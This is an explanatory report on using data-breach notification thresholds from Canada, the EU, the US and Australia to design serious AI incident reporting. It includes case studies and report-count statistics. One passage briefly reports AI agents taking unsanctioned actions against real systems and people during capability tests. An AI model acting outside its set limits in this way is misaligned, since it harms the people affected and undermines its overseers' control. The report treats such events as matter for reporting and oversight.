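# Using data-breach harm thresholds for serious AI incident reporting

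## What breach notification and AI incident reporting are for

A data breach occurs when personal information is lost, or is accessed or disclosed without permission. For example, a thief might take a laptop full of patient files, a hacker might copy a shop's customer database, or a clerk might email a payslip to the wrong person. Laws in many countries require the organisation that held the information to tell a regulator about some breaches, and sometimes to tell the people affected as well. AI incident reporting is a newer, similar duty for companies that develop or run AI systems. They must tell a public authority when a system has contributed to serious harm or, under a few schemes, nearly done so.

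Neither kind of law can require a report of every event, so someone has to decide which events are serious enough to report. Lawmakers have worked on that question for much longer with data breaches than with AI. The OECD (2013), a policy forum of mostly wealthy countries, added breach notification to its privacy guidelines more than a decade ago. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the OECD still described "AI incident" as an emerging term in 2024.

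### Two messages after a breach

*Personal data breaches*, a guide by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a company that pays an IT firm to store its customer records. The IT firm finds an intruder on its network and tells the company. Because the company is responsible for the data, it must decide whether to report to the regulator and whether to warn its customers.

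A breach notice is meant to help people protect themselves. Someone who knows about the breach can change a leaked password, or be suspicious of an email claiming to be from their bank if a thief has their account details. The notice therefore has to be plain and practical, and the ICO expects it to describe the likely consequences and, where possible, the steps the reader can take.

The regulator uses a breach notification to decide whether to investigate or step in. For that it needs to know roughly how many people and records are involved, the likely consequences, and what the organisation has done so far to limit them. The ICO, for example, can compel an organisation to warn its customers if it thinks the risk to them is high and the organisation has not warned them. The OECD also expects reports, taken together, to provide evidence on how many breaches happen, how severe they are and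 what causes them. It gives the usual reason for making notification compulsory, which is that companies have little incentive to volunteer news that damages their reputation.

Notices to the regulator and to affected individuals serve different purposes, so they can have different thresholds. A British organisation must tell the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, but it must tell individuals only when the risk to them is high. For example, a hospital that accidentally discloses patient records has to tell the patients, while a university that deletes its alumni contact details and then restores them from a backup does not have to tell the alumni. Occasionally the regulator should know about a breach before the public does. The OECD mentions cases where a notice would increase the danger to people or interfere with a police investigation.

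### What AI incident reports are for

Sidhu and colleagues' basic case for incident reporting is that AI systems, once in use, can fail in ways that no pre-release test anticipated. Collecting those failures lets investigators find causes, hold someone responsible and prevent a repeat. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to figures cited in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Frameworks differ on what a single report should do. Some call for enough detail to work out why the system failed, while others need only a flag that something deserves a closer look.

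AI incident reporting often has no obvious counterpart to the warning that breach notification gives victims. When a customer database is stolen, its records show whom to warn. When the stolen data is a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it), nobody yet knows who will suffer, or whether anyone will. The people at risk cannot do much for themselves in such a case, so preventing harm depends mostly on the report to the authority.

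The argument from incentives is stronger for AI too. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) describe a "detection asymmetry": for most types of AI incident, the developer is almost the only party that can see the hazard, and it has the least institutional reason to report it. The developer often cannot see the harm, which happens outside its systems, whereas a shop that loses its customer database at least knows whose details were lost.

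Three kinds of event test these duties hardest. The first is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer or operator set, in ways they cannot reliably stop or correct. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. It is arguable whether all nineteen were losses of control, because an agent that oversteps but stops when told to is still under control, though its developer would surely want to know why it overstepped.

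Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. In one of the ten incidents that Gomez and colleagues examined, a state-sponsored group linked to China used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign.

Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights or data out of the system that holds them. Exfiltration of model weights is much like an ordinary data breach, in that someone takes something valuable and any harm occurs later and elsewhere.

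### The parts of a reporting duty

The harm threshold is the level of actual or likely harm at which an organisation must report an event. For example, the ICO expects organisations to report the theft of a customer database, because a fraudster could use the data, but normally not the loss of a staff phone list. Canada's threshold is a "real risk of significant harm".

The trigger is the full set of conditions that start a reporting duty, and the harm threshold is one of them. If a burglar steals the unpublished designs for a new car, the manufacturer may lose a lot of money, but a breach law does not apply because the designs contain no personal information.

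When all the conditions hold, the reporting clock sets how long the organisation has to report an event after learning of it. The UK allows 72 hours, so a firm that discovers a reportable break-in at nine on Monday morning has until nine on Thursday morning. It can send what it knows by then and supply the rest afterwards.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, a doctor sends a patient's records to the wrong colleague, who notices at once, tells the sender and deletes them. A sub-threshold record is an organisation's internal note of an event it did not have to report, kept so that a regulator can check the decision later. The university with the deleted alumni list would record what happened, what effect it had and how staff fixed it, and the doctor's misdirected file would go into the same kind of log. A law could also require organisations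 to report near misses, so *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which rates reporting arrangements, lists coverage of near misses as a separate criterion from having a reporting duty.

Definitions of an AI "incident" differ on whether near harm counts. The AI Incident Database includes it, whereas the OECD's definition and the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" depend mainly on harm that has already happened. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, and that AI does not yet have a widely adopted equivalent.

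### Two ways to get the threshold wrong

A high harm threshold excludes incidents that matter. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, but falls below the mass-casualty and billion-dollar thresholds in SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models. A high threshold can also exclude harm that accumulates across many smaller incidents. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced roughly 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Someone assessing each image separately against a threshold for severe harm could have gone weeks without finding one to report.

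A low reporting threshold can still miss many incidents if it counts only harm that has already occurred. Under such a rule, a developer whose model weights have just been stolen does not have to report the theft until someone is hurt and traces the injury back to it.

A threshold that is too low produces too many reports. The OECD warned in 2013 that requiring notice of every breach, however minor, burdens companies and authorities for little benefit, and people who receive too many notices may start to ignore them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency CISA will need billions of dollars over ten years to administer and review mandatory cyber-incident reports. For AI, it recommends defining reportable events broadly enough to cover unforeseen risks but narrowly enough to keep risk assessment manageable. That advice is sensible,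 but it does little to settle where the threshold should be.

AI also raises a problem of its own, because some harms are always above a low threshold. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A rule requiring a report whenever such harm occurs would apply every week, which Gomez and colleagues argue would make escalation meaningless. Excluding the harm from the rule would hide it completely. They propose that the authority look for abnormal changes in the harm's rate, severity or distribution, as financial firms do when they track fraud losses against a baseline. This is a reasonable approach to diffuse harms, but it is less useful for a single theft of model weights, which has no meaningful baseline.

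Over-reporting gets more attention than under-reporting because the people who have to write or read trivial reports complain about them. An event that should have been reported but wasn't goes unnoticed unless someone recorded it. This is much of the reason for keeping records of events below the reporting threshold. The ICO uses these records to verify that organisations are reporting what they should, which it could not do from the reports alone.

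Changing the threshold will not fix all underreporting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, notes that companies may not report events that clearly qualify because they fear exposing trade secrets. It offers European aviation as a counterexample, where regulators combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, remove identifying details from reports and do not blame the people who file them.

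### How often AI rules leave the trigger undefined

All of this assumes that a rule has a threshold, and many AI rules have none. Schwab and colleagues read the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty "AI middle powers", their name for jurisdictions that matter to AI policy but host no developer of the largest models. These include the EU, the UK, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. They used primary texts adopted or published by 30 July 2026, and recorded an absence only after a predefined search found nothing.

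Of the 105 records on serious incident reporting, 27 are operative provisions and 78 are confirmed absences. These are counts of records, not countries, so they do not mean that a quarter of governments have a reporting rule. "Operative" is also used loosely, since the 27 include recommendations as well as duties, and three of them come from a Brazilian bill that has been before the legislature for more than three years. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, including France and Germany, where the duty comes from EU law.

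Schwab and colleagues define a complete duty as one that specifies a recipient, a trigger, a reporting period and a consequence for failing to report. Most of the 27 provisions name a recipient but leave the trigger, the period or both undefined. Singapore's framework for generative AI recommends notification above a "materiality threshold" but does not define that threshold. Only six provisions set a definite reporting period, nineteen state no consequence for failing to report, and only three have both a period and a consequence.

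An undefined trigger can lead to both over-reporting and under-reporting, because a nervous company can report everything, a reluctant one can report nothing, and both can claim to have followed the rule. The authority then learns more about how willing companies are to report than about their AI systems. Schwab and colleagues caution that the number of reports under such provisions cannot measure how many serious incidents have occurred.

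They also found no binding duty to report a near miss in the sample. This finding is limited because they searched for duties triggered by serious harm that has already happened, and they acknowledge that the search could have missed a near-miss duty. The sample also excludes China and the United States, so it doesn't cover SB 53. The mapping is fairly good evidence that governments have been more willing to name someone to receive reports than to decide what those reports should cover.

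Some jurisdictions route AI incident reports through channels they already run for cyber-incidents, financial crime or data breaches. The advantage is that reports go to an established regulator with known contact details. But these channels keep their original reporting triggers. An AI failure that leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and produces no suspicious transaction may therefore not have to be reported, however severe its consequences.

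## How data-breach laws test for harm

A company usually has to decide whether to report a breach before it knows what has happened to the data, so harm thresholds in breach laws mostly concern predicted harm. The laws differ in how serious and how likely that harm must be, and in what a company must do when it can't tell whether the harm meets the threshold. Canada's test is the easiest to analyze because the statute names two factors to weigh and the regulator has published decisions that apply them.

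### Canada's test, step by step

Canada's main federal privacy law for businesses is the *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000). Its reporting duty begins with a "breach of security safeguards", a data breach that happens because the company's security failed or did not exist.

In Canada, a company must report a data breach to the federal privacy commissioner if it is reasonable to believe, given what has happened, that anyone faces a "real risk of significant harm" as a result. The company must also warn the people affected if the breach meets the same threshold. Canada's 2026 privacy bill would keep this test, according to the law firm Fasken (2026).

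The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, in *What you need to know about mandatory reporting of breaches of security safeguards*, tells companies to report a breach that poses a real risk, whether it affects one person or a thousand. A phone company that gave a woman's new address to the violent ex-partner she moved away from would have to report the breach, even though it disclosed only a single line of data.

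The Act's list of significant harms covers bodily harm, humiliation, damage to reputation or relationships, lost work and business opportunities, financial loss, identity theft, a damaged credit record, and lost or damaged property. Other harms can also count. Banks (2024), in *The Privacy Officer's Guide to Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act*, notes that the drafting seems to make any listed harm "significant" however small it is. A fraudulent charge of five dollars would seem to qualify because it is a financial loss. Alberta's provincial law has similar wording but no list, and its commissioner requires the harm to be important, meaningful and non-trivial. Banks thinks that approach is more sensible but doubts that a company under the federal law could rely on it for a listed harm.

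Next the company weighs how sensitive the information is. The Act does not define sensitivity, but medical and income records are almost always sensitive, and other information can become sensitive in context. For example, a stranger learns very little from a tennis club's leaked list of names and addresses, but the same kind of list from an HIV clinic discloses the diagnosis of everyone on it.

The other factor is the probability that someone has misused the information, is misusing it or will misuse it. The regulator suggests more than a dozen questions, most of which concern the following:

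- **Who has the data.** A thief is worse than a stranger who received it by mistake, but a boss or an ex-spouse can be worse than a stranger.
- **Intent.** Hacking or theft suggests that someone wanted the data for a purpose.
- **Duration and quantity.** Longer exposure gives more people a chance to find the data, and several pieces of information about one person are easier to misuse than one.
- **Protection.** Strong encryption may mean that whoever holds the files cannot read them.
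- **Recovery.** The company may have got the data back, or a known recipient may have promised to destroy it.
- **Harm so far.** A victim who has already found a fraudulent charge settles the question.

For example, suppose a phone company emails one customer's name, billing address and account number to another customer. The recipient reports the mistake, does not know the other customer and confirms that he has deleted the message. The regulator does not expect the company to report this breach, but that could change if the two customers knew each other or if the recipient never replied.

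"Reasonable to believe" is an objective standard. A company does not have to be sure that harm will follow, and a sincere but unreasonable belief that everything is fine does not excuse it.

### How sensitivity and probability combine

The Act has no formula for combining the two factors, so the best guide is how regulators have decided real cases.

In its *Investigation into Brinks Home* (2024), the privacy commissioner's office examined a mistake at a home-alarm company. An employee had entered a dealer's account number while setting up 102 customer accounts, which gave those customers access to the details of 3,340 others. The details included addresses, the type of alarm, the location of sensors and whether an emergency contact had a key. The office accepted that this information could be sensitive because a burglar could use it. But 82 of the 102 customers had never logged in, and the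 other 20 were ordinary customers who had done nothing to get the access. The office judged misuse unlikely and decided that Brinks did not have to report the breach, although the data had been exposed for at least several months.

The *Investigation into MGM breach highlights how to assess risk* (2022) reached the opposite conclusion. In July 2019 a hacker copied guest data from the casino and hotel company MGM and offered it for sale. The data covered about 1.9 million Canadians and included passport, health card or other government numbers for 5,635 of them. MGM argued that there was no real risk because the data was disorganised, possibly out of date and mostly not sensitive. The regulator's analysts found that they could put a sample into usable order without much time or effort.

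MGM also said it had no evidence that anyone had suffered harm. The regulator replied that misuse could have gone undetected or could still happen. MGM had bought a copy of the data from the seller in return for removing the advertisement, but the data went back on sale in February 2020, which is a good reason to doubt a thief's promise to delete stolen data.

A weakness of the MGM decision is that the regulator counted the sale on a hacking forum twice, first to find that names and birth dates were more sensitive than usual, and then to find that misuse was probable. This hardly matters in a case as clear as MGM's, but in a closer case it could make the evidence of harm look stronger than it is.

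Regulators and courts have disagreed most about data that is not very sensitive but that criminals will almost certainly try to use. Banks describes a 2011 decision in which Alberta's commissioner considered the theft of Best Buy customers' email addresses. The commissioner reasoned that even if each customer had only a one-in-a-million chance of falling for a fraudulent email, at least two people in Canada would be affected. Banks calls this an odd way to decide whether harm is speculative.

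The arithmetic is nearly right. Among two million people with independent one-in-a-million risks, there would be two victims on average and an 86% chance of at least one. But under this reasoning, the size of the breach decides whether it is reportable. An email address that would be reportable if it leaked with two million others probably would not be if it leaked with two hundred. In 2016, an Ontario court took a narrower view of a breach at Home Depot, finding little risk that the stolen data, including email addresses, had increased identity theft. By 2024, the federal regulator had not issued guidance on whether stolen email addresses alone are enough to meet the harm threshold.

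### What other laws require when the evidence is unclear

The UK's separate thresholds for notifying the regulator and individuals come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 33 requires a company to tell the regulator within 72 hours, where feasible, unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" (quoted in LexBlog, 2025). Article 34 requires the company to tell individuals only if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them. Member governments agreed their position on changes to the breach rules in October 2026, and EU institutions are still negotiating those changes, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

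The phrase "unless unlikely" is useful because it makes a company report a breach when it has no idea whether anyone will suffer, since it cannot then say that risk is unlikely. The GDPR's accountability principle also requires the company to be able to demonstrate its conclusion. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that guidance from EU regulators treats damage as likely when a breach involves especially private data, such as health records. The relevant harms go well beyond fraud and include discrimination, damage to reputation and loss of control over one's own data (Burg, 2021, *Risk of Harm Standards in Breach Notification*).

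The US health privacy law HIPAA has a stricter default. It covers hospitals, doctors, insurers and their contractors. If one of them uses or discloses health information in a way the rules do not permit, the starting presumption is that a breach has occurred. The organisation can rebut the presumption only by demonstrating a "low probability" that someone has compromised the information. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Proposed Model Data Breach Notification Law* (2024), a proposal by US privacy lawyers and other specialists, recommends HIPAA's four factors as a framework for other kinds of data:

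1. the nature and extent of the information
2. who received it
3. whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
4. how far the organisation has reduced the risk

If the owner of a stolen laptop traces it to a pawnshop and an examination shows that nobody opened or copied the files, that would rebut the presumption. A promise to delete the files might also rebut it if it came from an employee or a regular supplier, but probably not from a stranger.

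HIPAA's current test replaced an earlier one based on harm. It expressly puts the burden of proof on the organisation, which has to show that the data is probably safe. Whether data is safe is easier to investigate than whether a patient will later be humiliated.

Under Australia's Privacy Act 1988, a company must report a breach if a reasonable person would conclude that it is likely to result in serious harm to any of the people affected. Australia's regulator interprets "likely" as more probable than not, so a one-in-three chance of serious harm would not be enough, though it could plausibly meet Canada's "real risk" threshold. A company that only suspects a reportable breach has 30 days to assess it.

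Australia also has an exception for effective remedial action. A company does not have to report a breach if it acts before anyone suffers serious harm and a reasonable person would conclude that such harm is no longer likely. An accountant who emails a payroll file to the wrong client, phones at once and watches the client delete it unread would qualify. The exception rewards companies for acting quickly, but it also gives them an incentive to believe that a fix has worked. MGM, for example, might have felt fairly confident that its fix had worked in August 2019, after it paid to have the advertisement removed.

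If the Australian regulator takes a company to court for failing to report a breach, the regulator must prove that the breach met the threshold. Canada's position is less settled. In 2016 hackers took data about Uber's drivers, and Uber paid them and received their assurance that they had destroyed it. Alberta's commissioner ordered Uber to report the breach because Uber had no concrete evidence that the data had been destroyed. But in a later class action, an Alberta court found the harm speculative because the drivers had no evidence that the data still existed. Banks infers that a Canadian commissioner would need at least some evidence of significant harm if a company's decision not to notify went to court.

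All fifty US states have breach laws, and they vary a great deal. California's, passed in 2002 and the first in the country, has no risk-of-harm test. A company must notify residents when it reasonably believes that an unauthorised person has acquired unencrypted personal information of the listed types. Most other states have added some test of harm, and where they put it in the statute affects the outcome:

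- In Ohio the risk of harm is part of the definition of a breach. An event that does not create a material risk of identity theft or other fraud is not a breach at all.
- In New Mexico a breach requires notice unless the company investigates and determines that there is no significant risk of identity theft or fraud.
- In New Jersey the company must establish that misuse is not reasonably possible.

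A company that cannot find out what happened to its data would have a decent argument for not reporting the breach in Ohio, but almost none in New Jersey. State laws also tend to focus on financial harm. If a dating site leaked its members' names and sexual orientation, the members could face humiliation. Canadian law counts humiliation as harm, but Ohio's general law is about fraud.

The Sedona Conference proposes a compromise in which the default depends on how sensitive the data is. For Social Security numbers, financial accounts and sensitive diagnoses, a company would have to notify unless it determined that harm was unlikely. For less sensitive information, such as a birth date or an insurance number, it would have to notify only if it determined that harm was likely. This seems better than a single default, because companies would be most cautious with the data whose exposure could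 do the most damage.

### What encryption changes

Encryption scrambles data so that nobody can read it without a key. When a laptop with strong encryption is stolen, the company has, for most purposes, lost only the hardware. Breach laws differ in how they count encryption in a company's favor.

The HIPAA notification duty applies only to "unsecured" health information, so it doesn't cover properly encrypted records. California also exempts encrypted data, unless the intruder probably also took a key that could unlock it. Illinois achieves much the same result by excluding encrypted data from its definition of personal information. The Sedona Conference objects to that drafting because a company may store a social security number encrypted and decrypt it for use, so whether the company "holds" personal information would depend on whether the number was encrypted at that moment.

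Article 34 of the GDPR excuses a company from telling individuals about a breach if encryption has made the data unintelligible to anyone not authorised to access it. Article 33, which covers notifying the regulator, has no express exemption for encrypted data, although good encryption will often make risk unlikely. Under Australian law, a company assessing the likelihood of harm should consider any security measures protecting the data and the chance that someone could get past them.

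Canada gives encryption the least automatic effect. When the government was drafting its breach regulations, many respondents asked for a presumption that appropriately encrypted data poses a low risk. The privacy commissioner's office disagreed, and the final regulations contain no such presumption. Encryption still lowers the probability of misuse, but the company has to assess each breach individually.

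That caution is reasonable because some older encryption methods no longer work well, and a company may discover months later that the intruder had the key. Encryption also only prevents people from reading the data. If criminals lock a hospital out of its only copy of its patient records, patients are in danger even if the hospital encrypted the records well.

### Scoring a lost laptop

Some regulators have tried to replace judgement with a score. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, developed the best-known method with the Greek and German data protection authorities. ENISA's *Recommendations for a methodology of the assessment of severity of personal data breaches* (2013) gives this formula:

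**severity = (data processing context × ease of identification) + circumstances of the breach**

| Part of the formula | Range | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing context | 1 to 4 | Start at 1 for simple data such as contact details, 2 for behavioural data such as location, 3 for financial data and 4 for sensitive data such as health records, then adjust for context |
| Ease of identification | 0.25 to 1 | 0.25 if matching the data to a person is extremely difficult, rising in steps of 0.25 to 1 if it is immediate |
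| Circumstances of the breach | 0 to 2 | Add up to 0.5 each for loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and 0.5 for malicious intent |

A total below 2 is low, 2 to just under 3 is medium, 3 to just under 4 is high, and 4 or more is very high.

The Canadian regulator's *2019 Breach record inspections* includes an example breach suitable for scoring, adapted from the records of real phone companies. An employee leaves a work laptop on a bus and never gets it back. The laptop has a password, but it isn't encrypted and can't be erased remotely. It may hold the names, contact details and account numbers of up to 8,000 customers, and payment account details or driver's licence numbers for some of them.

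Payment details are financial data, so the context score starts at 3. Names with contact details identify people easily, so the score for ease of identification is 1. ENISA's guide lists a laptop lost in transit as a circumstance that adds nothing to the score, because there is no evidence that anyone has seen the data. Nothing else adds to the score if the company has other copies of the files. The result is (3 × 1) + 0 = 3, which is just inside the high band.

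The score depends heavily on what "payment account details" means. Bank account numbers alone would reduce the context score to 2 and the result to medium. Full credit card details would raise the context score to 4 and the result to very high. If the context score stayed at 3 but a thief took the laptop for its data and posted the files online, the circumstances would add 1 and the total would again be 4.

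ENISA's method multiplies by how easily people can be identified, so this factor strongly affects the score. Health records score 4 if they carry full names, but only 1 if it is extremely difficult to match them to anyone. Encryption does not change the score, so an encrypted laptop would still score 3. Instead, the method adds a flag to tell the authority that the data is unintelligible, and another if the breach affects more than 100 people.

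This is because ENISA's score measures the size of the potential impact and gives little weight to its probability. Access by a few known customers, as at Brinks, adds 0.25 to the score, while losing a laptop on a bus adds nothing. In Canada, the main reason Brinks did not have to report was that the recipients were known and had received the data by accident, and the missing laptop was a reason the phone company had to report. ENISA also let national authorities decide which score should require a warning to individuals, so the formula has no reporting threshold of its own.

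The UK's ICO adapted the method for breaches of data it holds. In its *PDB Assessment Methodology* (2023), staff score each of the three parts from 0 to 2 and add the scores. The laptop gets 1 for financial data, 2 for readable data that easily identifies people and 1 for possible disclosure to strangers. The total is 4 out of 6, which is a medium score, and the ICO's table requires a report to the regulator only at 5 or 6. With strong encryption, the laptop would score 2, which is low. The two methods use the same three parts but differ on how serious the loss is and whether encryption matters.

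### The same laptop under five kinds of law

| Law | Does the company have to report or warn? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes, to the regulator and customers | Some of the data is sensitive, and the laptop is unencrypted and still missing |
| GDPR | Yes, to the regulator, and probably to customers with exposed payment or licence details | The company cannot show that risk is unlikely |
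| HIPAA, if the laptop were a hospital's | Yes, to the health department and patients | The hospital cannot show that nobody opened the files |
| Australia | Arguable | Whether someone is likely to get into the laptop |
| US states | Depends on the state | Whether someone "acquired" the data, and whether the state has a harm test |

The Canadian regulator itself gave the Canadian answer. HIPAA does not cover phone companies, so the comparison uses a hypothetical hospital billing clerk who loses the disk on the same bus. All four HIPAA factors would count against the hospital, because the disk holds financial details, the finder is unknown, there is no evidence about whether anyone looked at the data, and the hospital has no way to reduce the risk.

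Australia is the difficult case. When a company loses data, the Privacy Act first requires it to consider whether unauthorised access is likely, and only then whether that access would probably cause serious harm. Most people who find a laptop on a bus probably hand it in, keep it or sell it, rather than try to read its data. The number of customers does not help to show that harm is likely, as it did with Best Buy, because harm to any of the 8,000 depends on somebody getting past the same password. If the chance of that is 30%, the chance that at least one customer is harmed cannot be more than 30%. A cautious company would report the loss anyway, because a password alone is weak protection and someone who bought the laptop could read the disk without it.

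California has no harm test, but the company must still decide whether it reasonably believes that someone acquired the data. If it does, it must notify the customers whose driver's licence numbers were on the laptop. A name, phone number and customer account number alone would not require notice. In Ohio, the company would have to notify customers only if it also saw a material risk of fraud. New Jersey's law refers to access instead of acquisition, and to avoid giving notice a company there would have to establish that misuse was not reasonably possible, which it would find hard to do.

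### Vague words and interested judges

None of these laws defines how much risk counts as "real", "high", "material" or "substantial". The Sedona Conference complains that such terms leave the decision "very much in the eye of the beholder", and that identical facts can create a duty in one state but not in another. Scoring does not remove the problem, since the laptop case could fall into any of three ENISA bands depending on how someone read the phrase "payment account details".

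*What is the privacy breach risk self-assessment tool?* describes an online questionnaire from Canada's regulator. A company enters at least the types of information and the number of people affected, and the tool rates a real risk of significant harm as "Likely" or "Unlikely". The regulator warns that the result is guidance and not its official position. That is prudent, but a company with a borderline breach must still decide for itself.

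The company that decides whether the risk is high enough to require notice has a financial interest in the decision, because it pays for the notices and faces any lawsuits that follow. MGM began notifying some US guests and regulators in September 2019 but did not start analysing the Canadian data until February 2020, after the Canadian regulator had read about the breach in the news and contacted the company. When that regulator inspected a sample of breach records from seven phone companies in 2019, it found that a fifth described breaches that the companies had not reported but may have been required to.

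In a few US states, a company can't decide entirely on its own to leave people unnotified on the grounds that there is no harm. Vermont and Alaska require it to inform the state's attorney general, and Florida requires it to consult law enforcement. This makes an implausible claim of no harm riskier for the company, although the officials still depend largely on its account of the facts.

A company can also influence what evidence of a breach exists. The Sedona Conference warns that if the duty depends on proof that an intruder acquired data, businesses have a reason to keep fewer logs, because nobody can establish what was taken without them. Its model law therefore counts unauthorised access as a breach. Brinks had no detailed access logs, so it could not tell which of the 20 customers had looked at other people's alarm systems. The Canadian regulator criticised the missing logs as a security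 failing but still found that Brinks had no duty to report. Under a presumption like HIPAA's, Brinks would have had to show that the data was probably safe, and the missing logs would have made that harder.

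## What happens when a breach threshold is raised or lowered

Legislators and regulators have raised or lowered breach thresholds several times, and the number of reports usually changes afterwards. Only a few researchers have tried to establish whether the people whose data leaked are better off as a result, which is much harder to do.

### The US health rule of 2013

Congress first required notification of US health data breaches in 2009 without including a harm test, but the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added one when it wrote the detailed rule. Under its interim rule of August 2009, an improper disclosure was a breach only if it posed a "significant risk of financial, reputational, or other harm" to the patient. A clinic that faxed a blood test to the wrong office could decide that the patient was unlikely to be harmed and not report the error.

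Senior House members objected within weeks. They wrote to the health secretary that Congress had considered and rejected a harm test because it gave too much discretion to the organisation that had lost the data. Hospitals and insurers mostly supported the test.

In January 2013 HHS replaced the "significant risk" standard with the presumption of a breach that HIPAA still uses, and organisations had to comply from that September. HHS said that some organisations had read "significant risk" as a much higher bar than it intended, and that it wanted a more objective test.

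According to HHS's annual reports to Congress, organisations reported 222 breaches affecting 500 or more people in 2012 and 302 in 2018. Reports of smaller breaches rose from about 21,000 to about 63,000 over the same period.

That difference is more informative than the total. Under the old test, a hospital that lost 50,000 records would have struggled to call the risk insignificant, so the new test should have had little effect on reports of large breaches. A letter sent to the wrong patient was easy to dismiss under the old test. But over those six years, hospitals were also moving to electronic records and getting used to the duty to report. The new test probably explains a good part of the rise in reports of small breaches, but the counts can't show how much.

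### Canada before and after November 2018

Until 1 November 2018, companies under Canada's federal privacy law reported breaches voluntarily. In the first year of compulsory reporting, the privacy commissioner's office received 680 reports, about six times as many as in the year before. The breaches affected more than 28 million Canadians, when the population was under 38 million. The office also noticed more reports of breaches affecting very few people, often just one person whom an attacker had targeted.

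The count hardly grew after that. The office received 678 reports in the financial year 2019–20, then 782, 645 and 681 in the next three years. Either serious breaches were not becoming more common, which would be surprising, or companies had settled into reporting a certain kind of breach and not reporting the rest.

Canada's experience is weaker evidence about thresholds than it looks, because the government introduced the "real risk" test and the legal duty to report at the same time. Australia made reporting compulsory in February 2018, with a threshold at least as high as Canada's. Its regulator received 964 reports in the year from April 2018, roughly eight times as many as were made voluntarily the year before. Most of the increase in both countries probably came from making reporting compulsory, and would have happened with a somewhat higher or lower threshold.

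### What Europe's low threshold produced

British organisations sent the ICO about 3,300 breach reports in the year to March 2018, when most organisations had no legal duty to report. They sent about 14,000 in the first eleven months after the GDPR took effect in May 2018.

The Netherlands is a better test of the threshold, because Dutch organisations already had a duty to report. From 2016 they had to tell the regulator about a breach if it had serious adverse consequences for the protection of personal data, or a considerable chance of causing them. The GDPR lowered that threshold by requiring them to report a breach unless it was unlikely to create a risk. The regulator received 10,009 reports in 2017, 20,881 in 2018 and about 27,000 in 2019. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, since reports rose by about 70% in 2017 under the old rule.

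The law firm DLA Piper collects figures each year on data-breach reports across the EU, the UK and a few neighbouring countries. The daily average was 278 in the year to January 2020, 356 in the year to January 2022, 300 the year after, and 443 in the year to January 2026, or about 160,000 reports over that last year. The threshold was the same throughout. DLA Piper suggested that the fall to 300 might reflect companies' growing fear that a report would lead to an investigation or a compensation claim.

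Differences between countries are larger still:

| Country and period | Threshold for telling the regulator | Reports | Reports per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2019 | GDPR: unless risk is unlikely | about 27,000 | about 1,560 |
| UK, first eleven months of the GDPR | The same | about 14,000 | about 210 |
| Australia, year from April 2018 | Serious harm is likely | 964 | about 39 |
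| Canada, year from November 2018 | Real risk of significant harm | 680 | about 18 |

The two countries with the low threshold have far more reports, although the gap with Canada is smaller than the table suggests because Canada's count leaves out government bodies and most hospitals. But Dutch organisations reported about seven times as many breaches per person as British ones under identical wording, and Australia had about twice Canada's rate even though its threshold is higher. Reporting seems to depend about as much on what organisations believe the regulator wants, and what they fear it will do with a report, as on the text of the law.

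Regulators complained about the volume of breach reports. In September 2018 the ICO's deputy commissioner, James Dipple-Johnstone, said that its breach line was taking about 500 calls a week, and that roughly a third of the callers decided after talking to staff that they did not need to report. Some organisations were reporting everything to look transparent or protect themselves. More than 82% of the roughly 12,000 cases the ICO closed in the first year required no action from the organisation.

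Reports in that 82% can still be useful, because the regulator needs a report to learn that a company has already fixed the problem and warned its customers, and has nothing left to do. But the figure does show how much staff time a low threshold takes when it applies to every employer, school and dentist in a country. If the duty covered only a handful of AI developers, the threshold could be lower before reports took up as much of the authority's staff time.

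### The EU's plan to raise the threshold

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. LexBlog reported that companies would have to tell the regulator about a breach only if it was "likely to result in a high risk", and that they would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, would prepare a common reporting form. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, initial estimates put the savings from the package at €1 billion a year or more, but this includes savings from many changes other than those to breach reporting.

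The Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, supported both the higher breach threshold and the longer deadline in their joint opinion of 10 February 2026, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a presentation on the package. They did oppose the Commission's plan to change the definition of personal data, though. Their support for the higher threshold is decent evidence that regulators learn little from reports of low-risk breaches, but they are not neutral, because fewer reports would mean less work for them.

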